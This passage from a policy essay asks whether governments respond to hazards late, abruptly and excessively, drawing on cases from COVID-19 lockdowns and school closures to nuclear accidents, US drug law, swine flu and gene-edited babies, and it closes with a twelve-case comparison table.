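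Europeans then saw in northern Italy what was coming. Italy sealed off eleven towns on February 23 and locked down the whole country on March 10, as intensive care wards filled. On March 16 the Imperial team projected about 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the spread. That day the British government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. California issued a similar order on March 19, and about forty states had one by early April.

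### What a week's delay cost

The Imperial modeller estimated that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 3.4-fold in a week, so a lockdown imposed a week earlier begins with less than a third as many infected people.

The Columbia team estimated how many deaths an earlier fall in transmission would have prevented in the United States. Their model linked the country's 3,142 counties by commuting. Using reported cases and deaths, they fitted a separate transmission rate for each of the 311 counties with more than 400 cases, and a shared rate for each of 16 groups of the remaining counties. The team then simulated what would have happened if the fall in transmission that began on March 15 had begun on March 8. In the simulation, the country had about 35,000 fewer reported deaths by May 3, a cut of 54 percent, with a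 95 percent range of 44 to 64 percent. Starting the fall two weeks earlier cut deaths by 89 percent.

These simulations assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when far fewer had died. They do not separate the effects of government orders from those of voluntary caution. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University noted in NCRC's *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* that lumping all measures together makes the conclusions less useful, and that the conclusions apply mainly to dense metropolitan areas. The estimates stop on May 3, so some of the deaths counted as avoided might only have been delayed.

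*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) uses a more detailed model of England that separates care homes, hospitals and the wider community. It estimates that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, and that locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800. The 95 percent range for the earlier lockdown was 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, or about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved. The saving is smaller than the doubling time alone would suggest, probably because people were already meeting less before March 23 and because infections in care homes kept rising during the lockdown.

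The inquiry adopted the central estimate of 23,000 (48 percent) fewer deaths, and its summary said that modelling had "established" this. The statistics regulator objected that the wording conveyed too much certainty. In the inquiry's published reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah pointed out that the summary condensed an 800-page report and that the regulator was not disputing the conclusions. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports a harsher criticism from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who argue that the inquiry presented speculation as historical fact.

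The objection to the wording is fair, since a single figure hid a threefold range. But the evidence that delay caused many deaths is strong. When infections grow exponentially, even a short delay leads to many more deaths. In another model of England, from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, locking down a week earlier would have prevented even more deaths, about 34,000 by June 1, and shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35.

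That result matters to the debate over whether governments did too much, because earlier action might have reduced both deaths and restrictions. Hallett similarly concluded that if the government had introduced the milder restrictions of March 16 sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or "conceivably" unnecessary. Knock and colleagues caution that a smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity, so the second could have been larger unless the government had also introduced its autumn measures earlier.

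Autumn 2020 suggests that better information might not have led ministers to act earlier. Scientists had predicted a second wave, and testing was much better by then, but ministers in London did not impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September or early October. England locked down again on November 5. Surprise can explain some of the failure in February, but it can't explain this one. Scotland introduced strict local measures faster, and Hallett credits them with avoiding a nationwide lockdown there that autumn.

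### How sudden was the response?

The usual measure is the Stringency Index, from a University of Oxford database of government policies during the pandemic. It averages nine scores, each from 0 to 100. Eight cover restrictions on schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, leaving home, domestic travel and travel from abroad, and the ninth covers public information campaigns. The researchers graded each policy by level and took off half a level if it applied to only part of the country. School closing had a top level of 3, so a nationwide order to close every school scored 100, and the same order in one region scored 100 × (3 − 0.5) / 3, or about 83.

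The index measures how strict the official rules were, not whether people obeyed them or whether they worked. One strict region can raise a whole country's score, so the index is only a rough guide to the United States. It does not include testing, ventilation or vaccination.

The American and British scores were below 20 at the start of March 2020 and above 70 by the end. The two-year window that suits slower hazards is too long for judging abruptness here, because it would include nearly every measure. Governments also imitated one another during those weeks. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues found in 2020 that rich countries adopted much the same measures at about the same time, although their case numbers and hospital capacity differed widely, and that countries' decisions closely followed their neighbours'. Imitation helped governments that were late, but it also spread measures to places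 that might not have needed them yet.

### Stay-at-home orders

Critics of lockdowns argue that they saved few lives. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that found lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average. It argues that a 48 percent reduction from locking down a week earlier is therefore not credible. But the meta-analysis counted any compulsory restriction as a lockdown and compared countries that had one with countries that relied on advice. An average over many places, rules and dates cannot show what one strict lockdown would have done a week earlier, while infections were tripling.

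On the other side, Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that restrictions had prevented about three million deaths in eleven European countries by early May. That figure overstates the effect of government policy, because their model attributed nearly all of the fall in transmission to official measures, even though people were already staying at home. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare American businesses on either side of county and state borders. They found that customer visits fell by about 60 percent, and that legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that drop.

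If orders added little to voluntary caution, they saved fewer lives than their supporters think and did less economic damage than their critics think. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Public Health Intervention Strategies for Mitigating COVID-19 Pandemic*, which compares American states, offers some support for that premise. Five days after states imposed what it classes as lockdowns, the number of people each patient infected had fallen by about 0.6, but separate stay-at-home orders had almost no detectable effect by then. Caution alone might not have been enough, though. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany*, a modelling study, suggests that neither voluntary caution nor official measures would have contained the 2021 waves without the other, but it describes the assumptions behind its simulations as limiting.

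Whether the first British lockdown was worth its cost depends on the alternative. Suppose it cost £100 billion more than doing nothing. At about £2 million a life, a typical official value in Britain, it would break even by preventing 50,000 deaths. If each person who died lost ten years of life, and a healthy year is worth £70,000, the threshold rises to about 143,000. The Imperial projection of 510,000 deaths is far above both thresholds. But people would have taken some precautions anyway, and the lockdown's benefit compared with voluntary caution plus a ban on large gatherings is far less certain. By March 23 the lockdown was defensible because ministers had no tested alternative. Hallett thinks they had no choice by then because of their own failures.

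### Schools

Closing schools in March 2020 was reasonable too. Children spread influenza, and nobody yet knew whether they spread this virus as easily. By the summer officials had evidence from Denmark, which had reopened primary schools in April without a surge, and Sweden, which had never closed them. Jonas Ludvigsson and colleagues reported that none of Sweden's 1.95 million children aged 1 to 16 had died of COVID-19 by the end of June 2020, and that 15 had needed intensive care.

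Open schools did spread some infection. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues compared Swedish lower secondary schools, which stayed open, with upper secondary schools, which moved online. Teachers at the open schools had about twice the odds of testing positive, and parents of students there had 17 percent higher odds.

School closures did more harm than many officials expected. Dutch primary schools closed for only eight weeks, in a country with excellent internet access, yet Per Engzell and colleagues found that pupils lost about a fifth of a year's learning, roughly as much as if they had learned nothing at home. Children of less educated parents lost up to 60 percent more. In the United States, Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues used test scores from 2.1 million pupils and found that high-poverty schools that taught remotely for most of 2020–21 lost about half a year's progress in maths.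 Where schools stayed mostly in person, the gap in maths between rich and poor schools did not widen.

Remote teaching does not explain all of the learning loss. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs international school tests, found no clear difference in 2022 between score trends in countries with short school closures and those with long ones. Illness, absence and disruption hurt learning everywhere. The comparisons within the United States are more convincing, though, because pupils there sat the same or similar tests.

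By a rough calculation, a year of mostly remote teaching would have had to cut COVID-19 deaths by about a tenth to justify pupils' lost earnings. If it costs each pupil $10,000 in later earnings, a million pupils lose $10 billion, equivalent to about 860 deaths at the Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million a life. A million American schoolchildren live among about six million people, of whom some 7,500 died of COVID-19 during that school year. The Swedish results make a reduction of a tenth hard to believe over a whole year, though not over a few weeks of a bad winter. Closures that continued into spring 2021, when teachers could get vaccines, were an overcorrection.

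### Beaches and playgrounds

Rules against being outdoors are the hardest to defend. In April 2020 Hua Qian and colleagues reported that only one of 318 outbreaks in China, involving two people, had started outdoors. California still closed Orange County's beaches at the end of that month, and England kept its playgrounds shut until July 4, the day it let pubs serve customers indoors. A later review by Tommaso Celeste Bulfone and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of recorded infections happened outdoors, and that the odds of infection were nearly 19 times as high indoors.

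Officials feared crowds and shared surfaces, and a ban is easier to enforce than advice about distance. Those reasons might excuse a few weeks of bans. After that, the bans probably did harm by removing a safer place to meet. Governments could always have taken the less burdensome step of asking people to spread out.

### Macedo and Lee's critique

The fullest scholarly case that governments did too much is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee. They point out that plans written before 2020, including a 2019 WHO review of measures against influenza, rated the evidence for most restrictions as weak and warned about their costs. In their account, officials dropped these plans in March 2020 without weighing the costs, and scientists and journalists treated reasonable dissent as dangerous. They also find that before vaccines arrived, Republican American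 states, which generally had lighter restrictions, did no worse than Democratic ones.

Public health researchers reply that the older plans concerned influenza, and that Asian and Pacific countries used tracing and border controls successfully against this virus. New Zealand locked down in late March 2020, before anyone there had died of it, and lifted almost all domestic restrictions in June. They also argue that restrictions were meant to delay infections until vaccines arrived, and that simple comparisons of states are misleading because the virus hit some strict states, such as New York, before they imposed any restrictions.

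More careful comparisons of states partly support each side. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2023) found that states with more mandates had lower infection rates, but it was vaccination that was clearly linked to fewer deaths. Christopher Ruhm (2024) estimated that excess deaths from July 2020 to June 2022 would have been 10 to 21 percent lower if every state had copied the ten strictest. Mask and vaccine rules seemed to matter most, while school closures seemed to matter little.

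Macedo and Lee are more persuasive about how governments decided than about whether restrictions worked. Hallett, who wanted faster action, shares their criticism of the decision-making. She found that no government in the UK had planned for a lockdown or looked hard enough at what it would do to society, the economy and children. Francis Collins, who directed NIH in 2020, conceded in 2023 that public health officials tended to put no value on the disruption they caused.

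### Measures that stayed slow

While some restrictions lasted too long, governments kept doing too little of what would have made those restrictions less necessary. The United States did not post free home tests to households until January 2022, during the Omicron wave. WHO told the public in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists urged health authorities to recognise airborne spread, but the CDC did not recommend a specific ventilation rate, five air changes an hour, until May 2023. By then Congress had given schools about $190 billion in relief, which they could spend on ventilation but did not have to.

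Scientists produced vaccines remarkably fast, and Britain began the world's first vaccination programme in December 2020, but a lack of factory capacity limited supply. Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 that capacity for another billion courses a year would bring benefits of $576 to $989 a course, compared with prices of $6 to $40. On those figures, governments invested far too little in vaccine manufacturing, which would end the need for the trillions they were spending on economic relief.

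A minister can close schools by signing an order, but testing, clean air and vaccines need factories, engineers and contracts arranged months in advance. An unprepared government therefore resorts to the bluntest measures, because they are the only ones ready. Hallett describes this happening in Britain, where weak testing and contact tracing made a lockdown more likely.

### After the emergency

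Unlike airport security, the restrictions did not last. The UK lifted its last ones in May 2022, and in the United States the backlash limited what governments may do next time. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws weakening public health powers by September 2021. Pennsylvania's voters limited a governor's emergency declarations to 21 days unless legislators extend them. That works like a sunset clause, and Hallett also wants more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers. Other laws restrict the measures themselves. In 2025, Idaho barred businesses, schools and governments from requiring most medical interventions, which would seriously hinder the response to a deadlier pandemic.

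International action has been slow. WHO's members began negotiating a treaty in 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. The agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, does not bind any country yet because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating drug companies would aim to set aside 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests for WHO to distribute in a pandemic, and would donate at least half of that share.

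Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. In November they recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases could take part, and who would oversee the system. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, but one of the agreement's architects disagreed in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). If public attention fades as Downs described, delay is the greater danger, though a vague annex could also fail in its first emergency.

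The United States will not be part of it. President Trump ordered withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. WHO cut its planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In October 2026 the UN adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness, with only the United States and two other countries voting against it, according to Raw Story's *‘They are going to kill us’* (2026). The CDC's director had objected to "divisive ideologies" and to the unresolved terms on pathogen sharing and drug patents, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026).

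American rules on risky pathogen research, by contrast, became much stricter. Gain-of-function research alters germs, such as by making them spread more easily, to learn how they might evolve or how to counter them. The US government had paused funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017. COVID-19 revived the debate over it because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new policy within 120 days. The White House missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

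The policy came out in July 2026. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and for work involving countries of concern. Agencies had 120 days to publish guidance, and projects already on hold had to wait for that guidance. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report, says 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

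The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that its vague wording will confuse researchers, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports. A ban on making germs more transmissible could be justified wherever COVID-19 came from, since one escape could kill millions. Suspending tuberculosis research is much harder to justify, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it.

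A separate proposal is closer to how NIH handled recombinant DNA. In August 2026, NIH published a draft biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar (NIH, 2026). The policy would cover all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. NIH took public comments on it until October 19.

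## How common is the pattern across other hazards?

The four main cases are too famous to be representative, so a better test starts from a list of harmful events compiled without regard to how governments responded. Researchers have done this for natural disasters and mass shootings. Neither is a new technology, but the studies show how often a shock leads to new rules.

### Studies that start from the events

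*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether countries that had suffered unusually many or severe disasters went on to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. It covered 85 countries that had reported to the United Nations under the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 agreement on limiting damage from disasters. Each government scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. The researchers calculated how each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, then compared that change with the disasters it had suffered in the earlier period. They measured those disasters against the country's own history, because a flood that is routine in one country would be a shock in another.

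Most governments (63) reported progress. But the amount of progress had only a very weak, slightly negative correlation with the number of disasters, the deaths, the people affected or the economic losses. The result was much the same whether the researchers based the normal level of disasters on the past ten years or the past forty, and whether or not they adjusted for national income and starting scores. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their averages. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement of any country, while Japan reported none, even though the period included the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant.

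The scores are crude because officials graded their own governments without outside checks. They also average many activities, so they can miss a large reform in one field. Japan, for example, scored zero despite replacing its nuclear regulator in 2012. Another analysis did link national progress on disaster risk to several measures of disaster frequency and severity, so the question remains open. Still, if disasters reliably produced reform, a comparison of 85 countries should have shown some sign of it.

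One possible reason is that a disaster uses up the money and official time that reform needs. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, model this mathematically, with a storm that makes voters more worried about the climate but leaves the government with less money and official time. Only as an illustration, they compare countries after the storms that struck Western Europe in 1990. The four countries where the number of storms was most unusual passed fewer laws to limit greenhouse gases over the next decade than twelve of their neighbours. The comparison is weak, since the twelve included Britain and Germany, which the same storms hit hard. Local governments' responses vary too. Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* reports that some communities changed no policies after extreme weather.

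Mass shootings in the United States produce a clearer response, though not the one the popular claim predicts. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. It includes shootings that killed at least four people, at least three of them unrelated to the attacker, and excludes crimes linked to gangs or drugs. It compares the change in a state's gun legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same years.

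A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 percent in the following year. Mass shootings cause only about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths, and Luca and his colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each mass shooting death had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. This fits the theory that legislators respond to publicity more than to the number of deaths.

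The laws that passed depended on who held power. In states with Republican legislatures, a mass shooting roughly doubled the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions. In states with Democratic legislatures, it had no detectable effect on the number of laws. Laws that tightened restrictions increased detectably only after shootings that killed at least ten people, and that finding rests on only eleven cases. These crises gave the party in power a chance to do what it already favoured, whereas the idea of overcorrection assumes that a crisis pushes policy towards stricter rules.

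The estimates of whether laws tightened or loosened gun control are less certain than those of the number of bills. Two people classified each law from a summary, and the researchers excluded the 48 percent of laws on which the two disagreed. Comparing states with one another also hides any response that a shooting provokes nationwide. UCLA Anderson Review, a magazine that covers the university's research, describes later laws that tightened gun control and more than 400 towns and cities that passed resolutions against enforcing such laws.

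### Learning and reform after disasters

A new law does not guarantee that officials have learned anything. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland looked for learning in American earthquake and hurricane policy, using the history of federal legislation and *New York Times* coverage from 1990 to 2002. Coverage of hurricanes depended almost entirely on storms. Only 13 of 376 hurricane stories appeared when no hurricane was in the news, while 210 of 345 earthquake stories appeared when no earthquake was in the news.

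In 1988 Congress let the government add 10 percent to some of its repair grants to pay for reducing future damage, and it raised the share to 15 percent after the Midwest floods of 1993. But a state could get this money only after a disaster, when its officials were busy rebuilding, and up to 1996 the programme spent less than 2 percent as much as the government spent on general disaster relief. In 1997 the government began a programme that helped towns prepare beforehand. Its supporters credited it with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle in 2001, the year the Bush administration ended it. Birkland concluded that the idea of prevention had entered the law without changing how officials behaved. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), he warns that official inquiries into disasters can also produce reports that amount to "mere fantasy rhetoric".

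His evidence covers one country and two hazards, and deciding whether officials have learned takes more judgment than counting bills. But the evidence suggests that a burst of laws can leave most of the danger in place, which is closer to undercorrection than overcorrection.

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, explains that the book focuses on cases in which regulation typically did change, in order to study how it changes. The book therefore cannot show how often crises lead to regulation. The chapter mentions as exceptions Hurricane Katrina, which may have produced no significant change in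 regulation, and the American programme to cut acid rain, which became law in 1990 without a crisis.

The case studies are more useful for explaining why some responses are only cosmetic. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a talk about the project, Balleisen (2014) suggested that reform is more likely to be significant when the government has already invested in proposals that opponents blocked, when the harm is severe and has obvious villains and victims, and when people feel it could happen to them. He also observed that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because investigators need time to establish causes and officials need time to write rules. A two-year window would miss much of such a response.

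*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) traces the history of seven landmark American financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, and finds no consistent pattern of response to crises. Chance events and determined advocates mattered more, and the advocates' proposals often changed substantially in Congress.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a good test because the same technology had three famous accidents, and governments responded to each in a different way.

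On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained out of a reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held and little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. In 1975, a federal study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake without serious consequences. An engineer at the company that built both reactors asked it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

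The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission held up new operating licences for months. It ordered better training, clearer control rooms and evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant. In December 1979 the industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one, and chief executives see how their plants compare. They had reason to care about one another's ratings, because another accident at any plant could have shut down the whole industry.

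Reactor costs rose and utilities cancelled many projects. Critics blame the new rules for making reactors unaffordable, but orders for new reactors had largely stopped before the accident, so it is hard to say how much the rules added. American reactors also became much more reliable, producing less than 60 percent of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90 percent two decades later. Better training and management probably contributed.

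The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. On September 26, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One obliges a state to warn others of an accident that could affect them, and the other arranges emergency help. The IAEA could move quickly because it already had the experts and the Soviet Union was a member. The new duties also cost almost nothing. Neither convention covers how to run a reactor safely. Governments did not agree on a reactor safety treaty until 1994. That treaty relies on states reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties.

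The danger to neighbouring countries was not new in 1986 either. A fire at the Windscale reactor in England had sent radioactive material over continental Europe in 1957. The conventions were abrupt and, counting from that fire, 29 years late, but they were not excessive.

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A Japanese government panel had warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could strike that coast. In 2008 the plant's owner calculated that waves there could reach 15.7 metres, but it did not raise its defences in time. After the accident, the IAEA's members adopted a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed adding stricter safety duties to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. The contamination had mostly stayed within Japan, and tougher standards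 would have been expensive for every country with old reactors.

Japan itself created a new regulator in 2012 and much stricter standards in 2013. No reactor could restart until it met them, and none ran from September 2013 to August 2015. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the resulting rise in electricity prices had led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 deaths by 2014. The standards addressed a real weakness, but keeping every plant closed during the review may have done more harm than good.

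### The German phase-out

Germany is the usual example of overcorrection after Fukushima. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of German reactors by an average of twelve years. Days after the 2011 tsunami it suspended the extension, and that summer parliament voted to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

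The Fukushima accident alone does not explain this, since France and Britain kept their reactors. In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017) compared 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. They suggest that policy is more likely to change when protesters have public support and major political allies, but because they studied so few countries, they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. Germany had a long-standing anti-nuclear movement and a strong Green party, which won the leadership of the state of Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the tsunami.

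Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha published the best-known estimate of the cost in 2022. They used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, which an earlier version of the paper put at about 1,100 a year.

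Supporters of the phase-out reply that this leaves out its main benefit, avoiding a catastrophe. The Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion in 2016, or about €175 billion. By the break-even formula, closures costing €3 billion to €8 billion a year would have had to prevent an accident that expensive every 20 to 60 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, with two accidents that contaminated large areas. At that rate, the eight reactors Germany closed would have had one about every 900 years. An accident in a crowded country might cost several times as much as Fukushima did, but it would have to cost at least fifteen times as much for the closures to break even.

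The phase-out may have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster, but those plants could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. Estimates of deaths from air pollution are uncertain, but even the low end of the range is well above the expected number of deaths from reactor accidents.

The most serious objection is that the cost of the 2011 decision depends on the baseline. In 2002, with no recent accident to prompt it, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that limited how much electricity each reactor could produce and would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. Merkel's government abandoned that plan in 2010, only months before Fukushima, and extended the reactors' lives. The 2011 decision was very expensive compared with the 2010 extension, but compared with the 2002 law it mainly closed the oldest reactors a few years earlier. The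 closures were probably excessive, but much of the excess came from a policy that politicians had chosen in calm conditions.

### American drug law after 1937 and 1962

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

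The FDA had been asking for a stronger law since 1933, but drug makers and the publishers who depended on their advertising resisted. Congress passed one in June 1938, within a year of the deaths. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it only if the agency raised no objection within a set time. The law helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. The drug caused severe defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but in only a small number in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

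News of the thalidomide disaster reached the American public in July 1962 and revived a drug bill that had stalled in the Senate. Congress passed it by October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. But the disaster had mostly happened in other countries, and existing law had already kept thalidomide off the US market. The effectiveness requirement addressed a different problem and would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

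Economists have disagreed ever since about whether the 1962 law went too far. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, and that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics answered that the number had been falling since the late 1950s, and in other countries too. There were also many useless drugs to remove, since the FDA reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962 and found 1,051 ineffective. In 1992, under pressure from AIDS patients, the agency began approving some drugs for serious diseases on earlier evidence, which suggests that the original procedure had been too slow for those drugs.

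### A vaccine for an epidemic that never came

The 1976 swine flu programme is an exception to the pattern of delay, because the government acted before an epidemic had begun. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had infected around 200 others on the base. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million in April. Voluntary vaccination began in October, although nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix, and more than 40 million people took part. Officials stopped the programme in December because the vaccine had caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

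The programme passes the cost test easily. Suppose that a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, about as many as the 1968 flu did, that vaccination would have saved half of them, and that each life was worth only $500,000 at the time. Spending $135 million would have broken even if the chance of a pandemic was one in 185, and few experts in March 1976 would have put the chance lower than that.

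However, it fails the test of whether a less burdensome measure would have done nearly as well. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Russell Alexander, a member of the federal vaccine advisory committee, raised that option before the president decided. Stockpiling was risky because flu can spread faster than a country can vaccinate, but by October several months without a case had made waiting much safer. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it as a single decision, with no set point for reconsidering.

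### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Scientists had warned in *Nature* and *Science* in March 2015 that nobody should yet use it to make changes that children would inherit.

China's health ministry forbade fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos in 2003, though the penalties were slight, and many other countries had also banned the practice before the episode. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A year later China made implanting a gene-edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, and the law took effect in March 2021. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) uses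 the episode as an example of rules arriving only after someone had done what they prohibit. That is right about the criminal penalties but too simple given the earlier bans.

The response was quick and narrow. It did not stop laboratory research on embryos, and the ban does little harm to patients because couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have doctors select an unaffected embryo. Strict rules already existed in this case, but the government failed to enforce them.

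### Twelve cases compared

The table applies the same questions to these cases and the four main ones. Where the first binding rule was weak, the date of the first effective one follows in brackets. "Abrupt" again refers to the two years after the trigger.

| Hazard | Warning | First binding rule | Trigger | Abrupt? | Later loosened? | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1974 | 1976 | None | No | Yes, from 1978 | Briefly, in part |
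| CFCs | 1974 | 1977 (1987 worldwide) | Ozone hole, 1985 | No | No, tightened | No |
| Attacks on airliners, US | 1988 | 1990 (2002) | September 11, 2001 | Yes | In part | In part |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | January 2020 (March 2020) | Deaths in Italy | Yes | Yes, by 2022 | In part |
| Operator error at reactors, US | 1975 | 1979 | Three Mile Island | Yes | Mostly kept | Disputed |
| Reactor accidents that cross borders | 1957 | 1986 | Chernobyl | Yes | No | No |
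| Tsunamis at reactors, Japan | 2002 | 2011 (2013) | Fukushima | Yes | Only the age limit | Disputed |
| Reactor accidents, Germany | 1957 | 1959 | Fukushima | Yes | By a few months | Probably |
| Unsafe medicines, US | 1933 | 1938 | Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Yes | No, tightened | No |
| Thalidomide, US | 1961 | 1962 | News reports, 1962 | Yes | In part, 1992 | Disputed |
| Swine flu, US | 1976 | 1976 | Death at Fort Dix | Yes | Ended in 1976 | Yes |
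| Gene-edited babies, China | 2015 | 2003 (2021) | Births in 2018 | Yes | No | No |

The number of cases that show delay depends heavily on which rule is taken to end it. In four of the twelve cases, more than three years passed between the warning and the first binding rule: operator error, cross-border accidents, tsunamis and unsafe medicines. Measuring to the first effective rule instead adds CFCs, airliners and gene-edited babies. COVID-19 brings the total to eight, because six weeks is a long delay in a fast-growing epidemic. Ten cases show an abrupt response. Five responses look at least partly excessive, and three more are disputed.

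Only two cases, airport security and COVID-19, show delay, abruptness and excess together, and in both only some of the measures were excessive. If the critics are right about Three Mile Island and Japan's reactor shutdown, the total rises to four. If delay is measured up to the first binding rule, no case clearly shows all three. Delayed responses also do not seem more prone to excess than prompt ones. Two of the eight delayed responses look partly excessive, compared with three of the four prompt ones (the recombinant DNA rules, the German closures and the swine flu programme).

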